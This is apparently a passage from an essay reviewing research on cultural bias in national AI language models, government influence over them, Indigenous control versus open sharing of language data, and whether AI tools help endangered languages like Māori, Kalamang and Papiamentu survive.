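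Chae and colleagues cite one study that found that training a model on many languages doesn't necessarily reduce its Western bias, and another that found that enlarging a model or fine-tuning it on more Korean text doesn't necessarily improve its knowledge of Korean language and culture. Their own ratings of Thai answers are consistent with these findings.

These findings show that training on local text isn't enough, though it may still have an effect. Zhang and colleagues found that Emirati models had a larger advantage than others when answering local questions in Arabic. But a model can give correct facts about a country without reflecting its people's assumptions. For example, it might correctly describe an Emirati wedding and still suggest a white dress and a tiered cake to someone planning one.

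Many national models aren't trained mainly on local text. Many started as foreign models, and South Korea's Solar Open 2 was trained mostly on English text. To reduce cultural bias, developers would have to choose local text for its content, have local people write and rate answers, and test which culture the model's answers reflect when a prompt doesn't name a country.

### Governments and the national culture

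A government that funds a model can choose its training text, its fine-tuning examples and the subjects it must refuse to discuss. The government could use these choices to correct foreign stereotypes, or to present one official version of the country's history and culture. Chae and colleagues didn't test whether national models favour the government's view, and there is too little evidence to say how often state funding leads them to do so.

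State control of the web can affect a model even if nobody interferes with its training. GPT-4o's answers differed most from survey responses in countries including Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, and Kazemi and colleagues report that three of these four score poorly on internet freedom. If people can't criticise the government online, a model that learns from local websites will underestimate how many of them disagree with the government. A national model that relies more on those websites could be less accurate about people's real opinions than a foreign one.

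Surveys don't fully solve this problem. In China, the World Values Survey lacked 18 of the questions that Kazemi and colleagues chose, including some on elections. Researchers therefore can't use it to check whether a Chinese model represents people's views on those subjects.

Even a model that matched the national survey perfectly could be unfair, because the survey average can hide large differences between regions, religions and generations, and minorities have little effect on it. Kazemi and colleagues also ask whether a model should reproduce values that penalise groups such as gay people. An assistant can explain that most people in a country disapprove of homosexuality without treating a gay user with disapproval.

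Adapted models are well suited to testing for political influence. Researchers could put the same questions about past governments, current ministers and minority rights to the national model and the foreign model it came from, in both the national language and a minority one. If only the national model avoided a subject, its new training or added filters would be the likely cause. The foreign model isn't a neutral standard, though, because its developers also made choices about what it should say.

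### Who may use a language's data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, restricts how others can use its language data because it believes Māori should decide what happens to recordings of their language. Others argue that speakers benefit most if anyone can use such data.

*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI*, a review of AI projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut, explains the ideas behind the first position, including Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data from and about their communities. It also covers data colonialism, a concept that compares the taking of data with the taking of land and resources. Agarwal and colleagues describe a common form of data colonialism, in which companies use poorly paid workers outside the West to build models that serve those workers badly.

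Communities also have practical reasons to restrict their data. A company that needs permission may have to pay, share the finished model or let speakers test it first. Recordings of elders can include family histories or ceremonies that were never meant for the public. Publishing is also hard to reverse, because a community can't recall copies that developers have already downloaded or remove what a model has learned from them.

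The first argument for open data is that language data is scarce. Peppin and colleagues note that easily available data covers only about 1,500 of the world's 7,000 languages. If developers have to negotiate separately for data in each of the others, most will probably leave those languages out. Their speakers would still use global chatbots, which would continue to work badly in those languages. Open data also lets a student or a small local company build something without hiring a lawyer, and lets outside researchers check a developer's claims.

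Peppin and colleagues work for Cohere, an AI company that benefits from open data, but they have also helped to produce such data. Their Aya project relied on volunteers to extend a model to 101 languages. Some volunteers lost their internet connection or electricity during meetings, and work on Burmese, which had begun with 35 people, stopped suddenly when civil war broke out. The organisers sent contributors thank-you gifts but couldn't get them to Somalia or Yemen. Supporters of community control could fairly ask whether a gift is enough when companies can use the results commercially.

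The two sides disagree less on some questions than they seem to. Peppin and colleagues ask for open test sets and for long-term funding of people who prepare data in endangered languages. A community could publish a test and keep its recordings private. Developers would learn how badly their models perform and would have a reason to ask for the recordings. The community should keep some of the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train on them.

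The hardest question is who should decide how a language's data is used. A broadcaster or tribal council may have the trust of most speakers, but others may prefer a better chatbot now to more control later, and speakers who have moved abroad may have no vote. National governments have a weaker claim to decide for minorities, especially if they once suppressed the language. A community's own institutions should have the final say over recordings made within it, because the community bears most of the harm if something goes wrong. This argument is weaker for ordinary public text in a language with millions of speakers, such as Swahili, where no single institution could represent everyone.

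### Whether AI helps languages survive

AI can make it much easier to record and use a small language. Kazemi and colleagues cite AfricanVoices, a project that collected speech data for 12 African languages. It produced intelligible synthetic speech from as little as 25 minutes of recordings, even when they were made in poor conditions.

Linguists' existing records can also be used to build translation systems. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes doing this with grammar books for three languages, including Kalamang, an endangered language of Indonesia, and Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect in Switzerland. The researchers set aside 500 sentences from each book for testing, used about 800 others to generate more examples, and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the resulting data. Sentences in a grammar book are usually tidier than everyday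 speech, so a system that does well on them may still struggle with conversation.

Learners could use these tools to hear words, look up grammar or practise a conversation when no fluent speaker is nearby. But they are the people least able to notice mistakes. Thousands of students could learn errors from a chatbot that writes poor Irish, and those students may outnumber the fluent speakers who could correct them. Teachers would be safer using AI to find and organise recordings of real speakers than to generate new sentences.

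No one knows whether any of this leads people to keep speaking a language. A language survives if parents speak it with their children, and counts of downloads, Wikipedia articles or chatbot messages don't measure that. The students Bush and colleagues observed wrote to a chatbot mostly in English, but many still spoke Papiamentu or Papiamento with their families.

Those two varieties also show that a language can do well without much help from technology. Together they have at most about 350,000 speakers, and major translation systems added Papiamento only in 2022 and Papiamentu in 2024. Yet Papiamentu is the main language in 78.8% of homes in Curaçao, and about 78% of people in Aruba speak Papiamento at home, alone or with another language. Curaçao's primary schools teach in Papiamentu. Most people around a child on these islands speak the language, which isn't true for children in many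 minorities elsewhere.

AI could still speed up a language decline that has other causes, as Kazemi and colleagues warn, if governments move their services to chatbots that don't understand minority languages. Researchers could study this by introducing an AI tool in some communities before others and recording, over several years, which language parents use with young children. They would need to run the same study where a government replaces local staff with a chatbot in the national language.
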